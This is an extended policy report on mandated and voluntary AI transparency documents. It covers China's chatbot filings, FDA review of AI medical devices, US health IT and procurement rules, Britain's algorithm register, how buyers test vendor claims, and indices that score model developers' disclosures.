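In China, companies must file many AI services with the government before offering them to the public. The rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators have applied this requirement broadly to public chatbots. Services that companies use only internally are exempt.

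The company files with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The filing includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the company's rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Guidance from 2024, which a national standard largely adopted the next year, sets unusually exact requirements. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from discrimination to content that violates "core socialist values". When people check the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

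These are clearer pass marks than any in Californian or European law, and the limit on wrong refusals is a sensible addition. But a company can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and many of the risks concern political censorship rather than safety.

The public sees very little of the filing. The regulator publishes lists of approved services with their names, providers and filing numbers. Providers must state a service's intended users and purpose, which resembles the intended uses in a transparency note. An app built on another company's filed model must display that model's name and filing number, so users know which model it runs on.

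A provider that breaks the rules can receive a warning or an order to fix the problem or suspend the service. It may also face fines under China's cybersecurity and data protection laws.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process is voluntary. The G7 countries began it in 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire that companies can use to report how they follow the code. The OECD published the first 20 reports that April, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

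The questionnaire has seven parts: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency about systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. The answers are public on the OECD's website. They describe a company's general practices, such as whether it uses outside red teamers, but rarely how a particular model performed. They can also contain details that are hard to find in product documents. For example, Microsoft's definitions of sensitive, restricted and unsupported uses come from its Hiroshima report.

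The OECD doesn't check whether the answers in a company's Hiroshima report are true, and a company that stops reporting faces no penalty. But if a large frontier developer misdescribes its management of catastrophic risk in the report, California's ban on misleading statements could apply.

### The regimes compared

The dates are those in force in December 2026, and the table leaves out the federal bills because none has passed.

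| Regime | Who must disclose | What | When | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; makers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, information for builders and a training data summary; for high-risk systems, a technical file and instructions for use | New models since August 2025; high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Regulators, builders, customers and the public, each receiving different documents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
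| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report; for large developers, also a safety framework and risk summaries | By each deployment; framework reviewed yearly | Public; incidents and internal risks to the state | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Summary of training data | Before release or substantial modification | Public | None in the law itself |
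| New York, RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus an ownership and contact statement from large developers | From January 1, 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Public and the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | As in SB 53, plus an ownership statement and yearly audit reports | In force January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
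| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Providers of generative and high-impact AI; developers of the largest models | AI notices; main points of risk and user protection plans; risk results for the largest models | Since January 22, 2026 | Users and the public; risk results to the ministry | 30 million won, after a grace period |
| China, generative AI filing | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Security self-assessment, test questions, keyword list and data-labelling rules | Before public launch | Internet regulator; the public sees the filing number and intended uses | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
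| Hiroshima framework | Companies that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire on company practice | Periodically | Public, through the OECD | None |

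## Rules for health products and government purchasing

California's transparency report has the same seven items whatever the model is used for. A regulator or buyer that knows what a product is for can demand more specific evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demands the most, because manufacturers must satisfy it before selling a medical device. The rules for hospital software and government purchasing are lighter, and some may not last.

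### What the FDA reviews before sale

Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Most AI devices reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA has a separate route for new types of low- and moderate-risk device, and the riskiest devices typically go through premarket approval, its strictest process.

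The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains what manufacturers should submit, including how the device fits into a clinic's routine, its risks, its training data, its cybersecurity and its performance tests. The test data should be independent of the training data, for example by coming from different hospitals, and developers shouldn't see it while they build the model. Manufacturers should set the pass mark before the study starts and report results by sex, age, race, hospital and brand of equipment. For a tool that helps doctors interpret scans, the main evidence is usually a "reader study", which compares doctors' performance with and without the tool.

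But the 510(k) route doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that small risks can accumulate as each device is compared with an earlier one. An AI device can qualify by comparison with a device that has no AI, if it doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. In these reviews, the FDA generally doesn't check whether the manufacturer follows its quality-control rules or require a plan for monitoring the device after sale.

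The FDA's AI guidance isn't binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor (2026)). The agency also plans draft guidance on generative AI. So far it has issued a discussion paper asking how it should assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA (2026)). In Europe, the AI Act's high-risk rules won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

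### Labels and the optional model card

Binding regulations already require directions that let people use a device safely. The draft guidance recommends that an AI device's label also say that the device uses AI, what its output means, where the training and test data came from, how accurate the device is for important groups of patients, and all its known limitations. If the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor should know this when the device suggests that diagnosis. The label should also define ambiguous terms. If a hospital recorded patients' sex at birth but the manufacturer's data used the sex patients reported, the device would receive the wrong input without anyone noticing.

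A model card is optional. The FDA provides a sample layout but says that manufacturers shouldn't treat it as a template. It also provides a completed example for an invented device that screens for "Disease X" using a ten-second heart recording. In the example, the manufacturer tested the device on 25,000 patients in five health systems. The device detected 84% of the people with the disease and correctly ruled it out in 83% of those without it. The success criteria, set before the study, required the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals to be at least 75% for the share of cases detected and 50% for the share of positive results that were correct.

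The best part of the example explains these figures in plain language. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, the device correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136. A clinic can use these numbers to estimate how many follow-up scans it will need. Microsoft, by contrast, published no scores from the clinicians who reviewed Copilot Health.

Even this example could mislead a clinic whose patients are at lower risk. Everyone in the imaginary study had received a heart scan within 30 days of the recording, probably because a doctor already suspected a problem. If 2% of a clinic's patients had the disease, the device would correctly flag about 17 people in 1,000 and wrongly flag about 167. Only 9% of its positive results would be correct, far below the 50% pass mark. A good label would include a second calculation for a lower-risk population.

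The FDA also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. A company that finds its device often misses a disease in older women might have to fix the device or restrict its use, rather than just add a warning to the label.

### Updating a device under a change plan

Some changes to a device require a new application to the FDA. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without new applications, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

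Suppose the Disease X device works with four makes of heart monitor and the manufacturer wants to add a fifth. Its plan might require a test on 2,000 recordings from the new monitor, with the original pass mark of 75%. Under the plan, the manufacturer could release the update and revise the label only if the device passed. Screening for a different disease would need a new application, because that would change what the device is for.

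The plan commits the manufacturer to a test before it knows the result, which few of the AI companies' own update policies do. But the FDA doesn't review each result before the update reaches patients, so a poorly designed test could let through a series of bad updates.

Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) reported a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Manufacturers may have been unsure what the agency expected. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025, so later figures could be higher.

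### How much approved devices disclose

The FDA sees far more than the public does. For most devices, the public gets a summary of the evidence behind the decision. Lin and colleagues examined the summaries for 691 AI devices that the agency authorised between September 1995 and July 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k). Most left out basic facts:

| Information | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
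| Study design | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Number of test sites | 81.6% |
| Share of true cases the device caught | 76.0% |
| Any assessment of bias | 91.3% |
| Demographics of the people studied | 95.5% |

Only six devices had evidence from a randomised trial, and only three summaries reported patient outcomes such as survival. Among summaries that reported a sample size, the median sample size was 300.

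These figures cover only what was published, and the FDA's reviewers may have had the missing facts. Some gaps are also less serious than they look, since a device that sharpens scans has no detection rate to report. But a hospital choosing between two devices can't use evidence that only the regulator has seen.

Disclosure has improved in some ways but worsened in others. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3% of the devices authorised from 2021 onward had a bias assessment, up from 2.5% of earlier ones. But the share reporting a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Among the 2024 devices, 15.5% of summaries reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for cases caught and healthy patients cleared.

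A later census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers devices authorised through December 5, 2025. It relied partly on automated searches of published studies and on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed some trials. Even if it missed ten times as many as it found, more than 97% of the devices would still be untested on patient outcomes.

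### Source attributes in clinical software

Much hospital AI, including tools that predict which patients will deteriorate or miss an appointment, runs inside electronic health records. ONC, a federal health IT office, certifies electronic health record software. Certified products support care delivered by more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

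In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) required vendors to give users "source attributes" for predictive tools supplied with certified software. These include each tool's purpose, uses to avoid, training data, fairness checks, results in outside tests, and update schedule. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks. They had to comply from December 31, 2024 (JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*).

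About a year later, the office proposed to remove the requirement. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. It would also "fully remove" what ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* calls the AI model card requirements. The public could comment until February 27, 2026, and in late August ONC's website still described HTI-5 as a proposal. If ONC adopts HTI-5 unchanged, the model card requirements will end on the day it publishes the final rule (Holland & Knight, 2026).

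ONC wants to remove the cards to cut vendors' costs. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, it also argues that nobody has shown the cards to be clinically useful, and that removing them fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The cards were originally meant to give clinicians the consistent set of facts they need to judge whether a tool is fair, valid and safe. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* adds that these narrow requirements were among the only federal transparency rules for healthcare AI.

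ONC is probably right that a doctor won't open a list of source attributes during a visit, but the hospital committee that decides whether to switch on a tool might read all of it. One year was too short to show whether the cards improved care, so the lack of evidence is a better reason to study them than to abolish them. If the requirement disappears, hospitals can still require the same list in their contracts. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a rural clinic would have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

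### What US agencies must request from vendors

Federal agencies must now request documents when they buy a language model. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-26-04, sets out the rules. The memo, written by the director of the White House budget office, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

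Every request for bids must ask for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles

The rules also cover language models inside other software, but not national security systems. Models under a free open-source licence are exempt too, although agencies should check them before use.

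A vendor with a published system card already has most of what the memo lists. The memo notes that such cards often include test scores and known risks, but it doesn't set a minimum for either. An agency buying a chatbot to answer questions about pensions could therefore receive everything on the list without learning how often its answers are wrong.

Agencies can request more information for sensitive uses, including the results and methods of bias tests, the system prompt, and any training that took place abroad. They can also ask about changes a vendor made to comply with the regulations of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The literal wording covers California as well as the European Union. The extra requests should concern truthfulness or neutrality, so the memo is a poor basis for asking about topics such as prompt injection.

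Many agencies buy through resellers, who may know little about the model. A reseller can also add its own filters and instructions, which the developer's card won't describe. Vought lists these additions among the optional requests, but an agency buying from a reseller should always ask about them, because the agency's staff will use the modified product.

Agencies should make compliance with these requirements a condition of payment and be able to end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Where feasible, they should add the terms to existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter on the new rules in May. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes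 Transparency Requirements*.

### Britain's public register

In Britain, the government body that uses an algorithm publishes the transparency document, so people can read about how the tool is used where it affects them. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has two tiers: a plain-language summary for the public and a detailed account for experts (Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*).

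The government introduced the standard in November 2021, a year after a scandal over an algorithm that estimated school exam grades and unfairly favoured private school pupils. Trials in 2022 with government departments, regulators and police forces led to the first six records, according to OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation. Publishing records became mandatory for central departments and many of their associated public bodies in 2025. By April 2026 the number of published records had reached 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI* on the OECD's AI website.

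The government also met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. This is progress, but the target left out the associated public bodies and any tool a department had failed to identify. A citizen who can't find a record therefore can't conclude that no algorithm was involved. The mandate doesn't cover local councils and police forces, whose decisions can affect people just as much.

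### Who checks the content

The prescribed documents differ most from voluntary ones, and from each other, in who has to check them:

| Document | Author | Check before anyone relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA submission and label | Manufacturer | FDA staff review the evidence and proposed label before sale |
| Update under an FDA change plan | Manufacturer | FDA staff review the plan; the manufacturer checks each update |
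| Source attributes | Software vendor | Certification covers the software's functions; hospitals must judge the content |
| Federal purchasing documents | Vendor or model developer | The agency decides whether they are sufficient |
| British algorithm record | Public body using the tool | A central team receives and publishes the record |
| Voluntary product document | Company | Whatever review the company chooses |

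Only the FDA requires a company to convince an outside expert before it can sell the product. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes ONC's criteria as functional requirements, so software could presumably meet them even if the accuracy figure it displays is wrong. A federal buyer can reject a weak system card but may not have the staff or access to test the model. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021), British public bodies fill in the template themselves and email it to the central team, which can spot a blank field more easily than a false answer.

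An FDA-style review of every new version of a general assistant would be slow and expensive. Change plans are the easiest part of the FDA's system to borrow. A company could agree with an outside reviewer on the tests and pass marks for its next several updates, then publish the results with each release. The reviewer would have to approve a new plan only when the product gained an ability the existing plan didn't cover, such as sending email.

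## How customers use the documents

For most AI products, no regulator checks the product document before the sale, so the buyer has to judge whether it supports the planned use. A sensible procedure is to compare the planned use with the intended uses it lists, find the version and settings the vendor tested, list what the vendor leaves to the buyer, test the gaps on the buyer's own data, and put the important points in the contract.

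### Comparing the document with a planned use

Suppose an insurer receives 50,000 claim files a year and wants software to send each one to the right department. It should write a description of this job before reading any vendor's documents, because the intended uses they list are often so broad that almost any plan seems to fit. The description should cover the types of file, their languages, the people who will use the product and the consequences of a mistake. A clerk who notices a misdirected claim can forward it the next day, but one that goes unnoticed may miss a legal deadline.

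A product's version and settings can be hard to determine. The February 2026 card for Microsoft 365 Copilot lists several OpenAI and Anthropic models as examples of what the product runs on, so a buyer can't tell which one will process its files. Microsoft tested the product with its safeguards on, but administrators can adjust some of the content filters, and a customer that loosens one can no longer rely on those tests. Microsoft limits which models its own engineers can use with GitHub Copilot on sensitive code, and a buyer could ask its vendor for the same option.

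The tasks left to customers can cost more than the licence. Microsoft tells customers who use Copilot for decisions about housing, jobs or insurance to make sure the people affected can understand the decisions, appeal against them and correct the data. An insurer would need to keep a record of each decision and have staff to hear appeals. Before it compares prices, it should work out who will do each task and what it will cost.

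*Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a University of California, Berkeley playbook for organisations, advises buyers to record what they don't know about a model as well as what they do. Buyers can then ask the vendor about the unknowns. The vendor may well have the answers, since internal papers can contain relevant details that never reach the public document, as *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) points out. It also helps to ask how the vendor arrived at an answer. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of vendors' self-reports in public purchasing, asked vendors what work goes into filling in each part of a form. A vendor that can name the test and the person who ran it is more credible than one whose sales team wrote the reply.

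Microsoft follows a similar procedure when it is the customer. Its Responsible AI Standard now has a chapter on deploying other companies' AI applications. Under these rules, its teams read the developer's documentation, evaluate the risks of their own planned use, and record the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead. Microsoft evidently doesn't consider a developer's documentation sufficient evidence, and its own customers should be just as careful.

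### When 92% accuracy becomes 88.4%

Suppose the vendor reports that its product sorts 92% of files correctly, a figure it measured in English. The insurer receives 30% of its files in Portuguese. It runs a pilot and finds that the product sorts only 80% of those correctly:

| Language | Files per year | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35,000 | 92% | 2,800 |
| Portuguese | 15,000 | 80% | 3,000 |
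| Both | 50,000 | 88.4% | 5,800 |

The overall accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted by the share of files each applies to: 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 80% = 88.4%. This is only 3.6 percentage points below the vendor's figure, but it means 5,800 errors a year instead of 4,000, or 45% more.

The breakdown also helps the insurer decide which files to check. Portuguese files make up 30% of the total but account for more than half of the errors. Checking every Portuguese file would take staff 500 hours a year, at two minutes a file. If they caught every mistake in those files, 2,800 errors would remain. Checking the same number of English files would catch only 1,200 errors.

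The pilot has to be large enough to give reliable estimates. If the insurer tested 200 Portuguese files and the product sorted 160 correctly, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 74% to 85%, and the yearly total from about 5,100 to 6,700 errors. Testing about 1,500 files would narrow the accuracy range to two percentage points either way. The insurer should draw the files at random from a whole year, since claims after winter storms may look different from claims in June.

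The insurer should also test English files, because the vendor may have used clean, typed documents, while the insurer's files include scans and handwriting. If accuracy on the insurer's English files were 89%, the total number of errors would rise to 6,850.

Pilots often measure how much people use a product and how much time it saves, because those figures are easy to collect. After Microsoft's personnel department began using Copilot to answer employees' questions, it reported a 20% increase in the number of cases it handled, and 72% of advisers used the tool each month. The company doesn't report how many answers were wrong. The team behind its customer-service agent does better by stopping a deployment if tests show that too few answers rest on real sources. The insurer should likewise choose its pass mark before the pilot and apply it to each language. If the mark were 85% for every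 language, the product would pass overall but fail in Portuguese.

### Statements and warranties

A statement in a product document describes the product, while a warranty is a promise in the contract that entitles the buyer to a remedy if it proves false. "Our tests showed 92% accuracy" can be true even if the product is only 80% accurate on the buyer's Portuguese files, and the vendor promised nothing about those files.

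Under American sales law, a seller's specific factual claim can become a warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, but general praise does not. These rules cover goods, and courts don't always apply them to software used over the internet. Vendors' contracts also commonly disclaim any warranties they don't contain and state that the signed text is the whole agreement. A buyer who cares about a claim in these documents is therefore safer if the contract includes it.

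The restrictions in a product document are often more binding than its performance claims. Microsoft reminds Copilot customers that they may not use the product in ways its terms and codes of conduct prohibit, but it does not commit to any level of accuracy in its Copilot card.

For the insurer, a useful clause might read:

> The product will send at least 90% of English files and at least 85% of Portuguese files to the correct department, tested on a random sample of 1,500 of the customer's files in each language. The vendor will give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, and the customer may then repeat the test. If the product fails the test and the vendor does not correct the fault within 60 days, the customer may end the contract and recover any prepaid fees.

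A vendor could reasonably refuse to guarantee accuracy on files it has never seen, or charge more for the guarantee. It has less reason to refuse notice of a new model. If a small buyer can win only one or two concessions, notice and the right to leave are probably the most valuable, because without them a new model could suddenly make its pilot results worthless. The buyer should also add the expected cost of errors to the price. At $12 of staff time per misdirected file, 5,800 errors a year cost $69,600.

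### Whether anyone reads the documents

This procedure assumes that the buyer knows the documents exist. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people in several countries between October 2025 and April 2026. Respondents included "builders" (developers and product staff who make AI systems or put them into products) and policymakers, a group that included advisers on AI policy.

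| | End users (250) | Builders (94) | Policymakers (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Say current transparency practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

End users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. The gap in awareness was much larger, which suggests that many users never reach the documents. But the users who knew of system cards were probably more interested in AI than the rest, so the average user might find the cards less useful.

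Smith and colleagues also asked builders to imagine choosing between AI models and to pick the three kinds of information they would find most useful. Thirty-eight percent chose limits on use, up from 15% in an everyday scenario. Only 19% chose evaluations and 13% chose independent audits. These low shares are surprising, because test results should matter a great deal in such a choice. Perhaps builders have learned that published scores rarely match the performance they see in their own use.

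End users' priorities also depended on the stakes. For an everyday question, 12% ranked limits on use among their top three priorities, compared with 44% for a health question. A company that wants people to know about a limitation should therefore show it when they ask a health question as well as in a card, because most end users have never heard of these cards.

These figures have several weaknesses. The researchers recruited most of the end users and builders through a website that pays people to take surveys, and found policymakers mainly through personal contacts. Many respondents couldn't say whether their AI tool had public documentation at all. Most importantly, the survey measured awareness and opinions, so it can't show whether reading a card led anyone to a better decision. In the research paper, the 32% is the share of end users who were aware of model cards, but Smith and Luka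 report it as the share who had ever "accessed" one. The share who have read one may be lower.

Designers need the documents too, because they decide what users see. In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) gave designers a realistic design task to find out what they needed to know about a model. They concluded that designers need ways to test a model directly as well as information about it. The insurer might learn more from trying twenty difficult files than from another page of description.

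The Berkeley work has influenced the documents themselves. Microsoft, which supported some of the research, says that partner research helped shape its 2026 card templates. It also says it incorporated insights from the Berkeley project into its own practices, but not which ones. The survey was still running when the first new cards appeared, so its final results can't have shaped them, though the project's review of existing tools might have. Google funded the playbook, in which Smith and Luka cite both companies as good examples. The sponsorship is a reason to discount the praise, but the survey results are not flattering to either company.

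### Downloadable models

A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers has no vendor to monitor the product, fix faults or provide a warranty. The model card may be the company's only documentation.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, though only 75.2% had safety-specific fields and 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. The researchers found no explicit licence for 15% of the models, so a company would have to ask whether it may use them at all.

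Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the depth of documentation, so a buyer can't assume that a model with millions of downloads has a thorough model card. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google generally mentioned more safety topics than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Two of the study's methods limit this finding. Chae and colleagues measured documentation depth by counting safety-related keywords, so "we did not test for bias" could count as much as a full table of bias results. They also looked only at very popular models, and a comparison with obscure ones might have found a difference. Still, if companies strongly preferred well-documented models, the effect would probably have appeared even among the top 500.

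Two gaps in these documents are especially troublesome for anyone who deploys the models. Many developers give only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without saying what they tested or how the model failed. They also rarely disclose in a consistent way which other models shaped theirs. Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers, and the new model may pick up the older one's weaknesses. Customers can't look up those weaknesses if they don't know which older model it was.

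Restrictions on use can be equally hard to find. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the cards or licences of the Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of their sample. A company could read everything that came with a model without learning which uses Alibaba wanted to rule out. Even if the company found the policy, the licence might conflict with it, because common open-source licences grant broad rights that leave little room for such restrictions.

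Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card covering a model's ancestry, its safety training and its observed failures under realistic misuse. This would help, but they rely largely on developers to adopt it voluntarily, and their results suggest that developers who make the effort don't get more downloads.

Until then, the company that deploys the model has to do much of the vendor's work. It should trace the model to its original developer, read that developer's card, test the model with any filters it plans to add, and then write its own product document for its staff. In return, it gets more control, because a downloaded model doesn't change unless the company replaces it. The insurer's pilot results would therefore stay valid as long as its files and settings remained similar.

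### The argument over shared responsibility

Customers who buy AI products from a vendor may still carry much of the risk. In the card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft calls responsible AI "a shared commitment between Microsoft and its customers". Critics can object that this wording moves risk to people who can't manage it, since customers can't inspect or repair the models and many have no one who knows how to test them. The card supports part of this objection. Microsoft asks users to check Copilot's answers and, in the same section, explains that people over-rely on AI mainly because its mistakes can be hard to detect.

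Vendors reply that only the customer knows what it will use the product for. Microsoft can't test Copilot on an insurer's confidential claims or decide how much a late payment matters. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) also argues for dividing the work, because researchers still know little about how decisions made while building a model affect fairness in later use, and the organisations that deploy it are closer to the people affected. But it also calls on model providers to study that connection and disclose whom they serve, or at least let outside researchers do the work.

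Microsoft also offers training and free software that turns written requirements into tests. Both help companies that have engineers. For organisations that only use Copilot, the tools Microsoft recommends in the card measure usage, adoption and business impact. An administrator could learn from them that 90% of staff use the product, but not how often it misleads them.

Whether the division is fair depends on the task:

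| Task Microsoft leaves to Copilot customers | Can they do it? | What they need from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a use is suitable | Usually, since they know the consequences of a mistake | Error rates for similar tasks |
| Check the answers | For a few drafts, but hardly for 50,000 files | Common types of error and ways to spot them |
| Let affected people understand and appeal decisions | They can run appeals, but may be unable to explain an answer | A record of the sources and model behind each answer |
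| Work out which laws apply | Large companies can; small ones may need a lawyer | Clear facts about the product and its data |

The vendors are right that customers must do some of this work. No general test would have predicted the insurer's exact result on its Portuguese files, but the vendor could have warned the insurer that the product was weak in Portuguese. If 1,000 customers each spend 20 hours discovering that weakness, they spend 20,000 hours on something they could have learned from one published test. They would still need to test their own files, but they would know where to start.

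A customer's ability to manage risks also depends on its size. When Microsoft deploys another company's application, it has specialists to assess the risks and, where feasible, works with the developer to fix problems. A ten-person charity has no such specialists and lacks the influence to get the developer to make changes. A vendor that sells to small customers should do more of the testing itself, choose cautious default settings, and leave customers only the tasks they can do with the information it provides.

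## How outsiders check the documents

A ten-person charity can't test an AI product the way a large company can, so it relies on outsiders who check product documents for the public. Some count what a company discloses, which they can do by reading documents online. Others try to find out whether the disclosures are true, which is much harder because it usually requires access to the model, the company's records or its staff.

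### Scoring disclosure out of 100

The best-known count is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from several American universities began in 2023. "Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which scores each company on 100 indicators about its flagship model, with one point for each indicator satisfied. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and energy; 30 concern the model and its testing; and 36 concern its distribution and use.

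The indicators are fairly demanding. A company has to name its five largest sources of licensed training data. It can earn one point for publishing the results of its risk tests at release and another for publishing the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat the tests.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven (30%) did, compared with 74% the year before. The researchers wrote reports for six more companies from public information. They used an AI agent to look for material they had missed and checked its findings by hand.

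The average score in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. This seems plausible, since few customers are likely to choose a chatbot for its transparency score.

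### Meta's and Mistral's falling scores

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. These figures overstate the decline because the researchers added new topics and made several indicators harder to satisfy between the two editions.

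The 2024 and 2025 editions of the index also scored different companies. Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were new, and all four scored poorly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the 17-point fall would have been roughly half as large. The companies that dropped out after 2024 also affect the comparison.

The earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, is also hard to interpret. In 2023 the researchers scored only what was already public, but in 2024 companies could submit new information, and they did so for an average of almost 17 indicators each. Part of the improvement was real, because this information became public, but companies disclosed it to the index and not necessarily to their customers.

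Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but left the researchers to compile one in 2025, which probably lowered its score. That can't explain the whole fall, since Anthropic also stopped writing its own report and lost only five points. Anthropic's long system cards presumably gave the researchers plenty of information. Meta's fall is harder to excuse because it submitted a report in both years. It never released a technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

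The safest way to compare editions is to track a single fact. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025. Changes to the indicators could not have caused that. Journalists or buyers checking whether a company has become more secretive should look for cases like this before quoting the totals.

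The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)). All three have successors, so the scores reflect companies' practices in 2025 and are a poor guide to the documents for current products.

### Other counts

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. This inconsistency makes the cards harder for people to read and is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to compare them with software. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and test metrics, but only about 65% mentioned safety tests, often superficially.

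Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated scorer. It searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The largest gap was in deceptive behaviour, where the models lost 148 of the 200 available points. At this price, a regulator could score every new model on the day of its release, but it should have people check a sample because three similar language models can easily make the same mistake.

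The Atlas gave xAI about 80%, while the Stanford index gave it 14 out of 100. The difference is probably mainly due to what each team counted, though they also didn't assess exactly the same models. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and severe risks and only 15% to data, whereas about a third of the Stanford indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. A company that publishes its refusal tests but discloses nothing about its data would therefore score well on the Atlas and badly on the Stanford index.

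Narrower counts are easier to interpret. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper from July, looked for public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators:

| Documentation | Generators |
|---|---|
| Card with sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material | Sora, Sora 2 |
| Card covering explicit content, but not children | DALL·E 3 |
| Card covering neither | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
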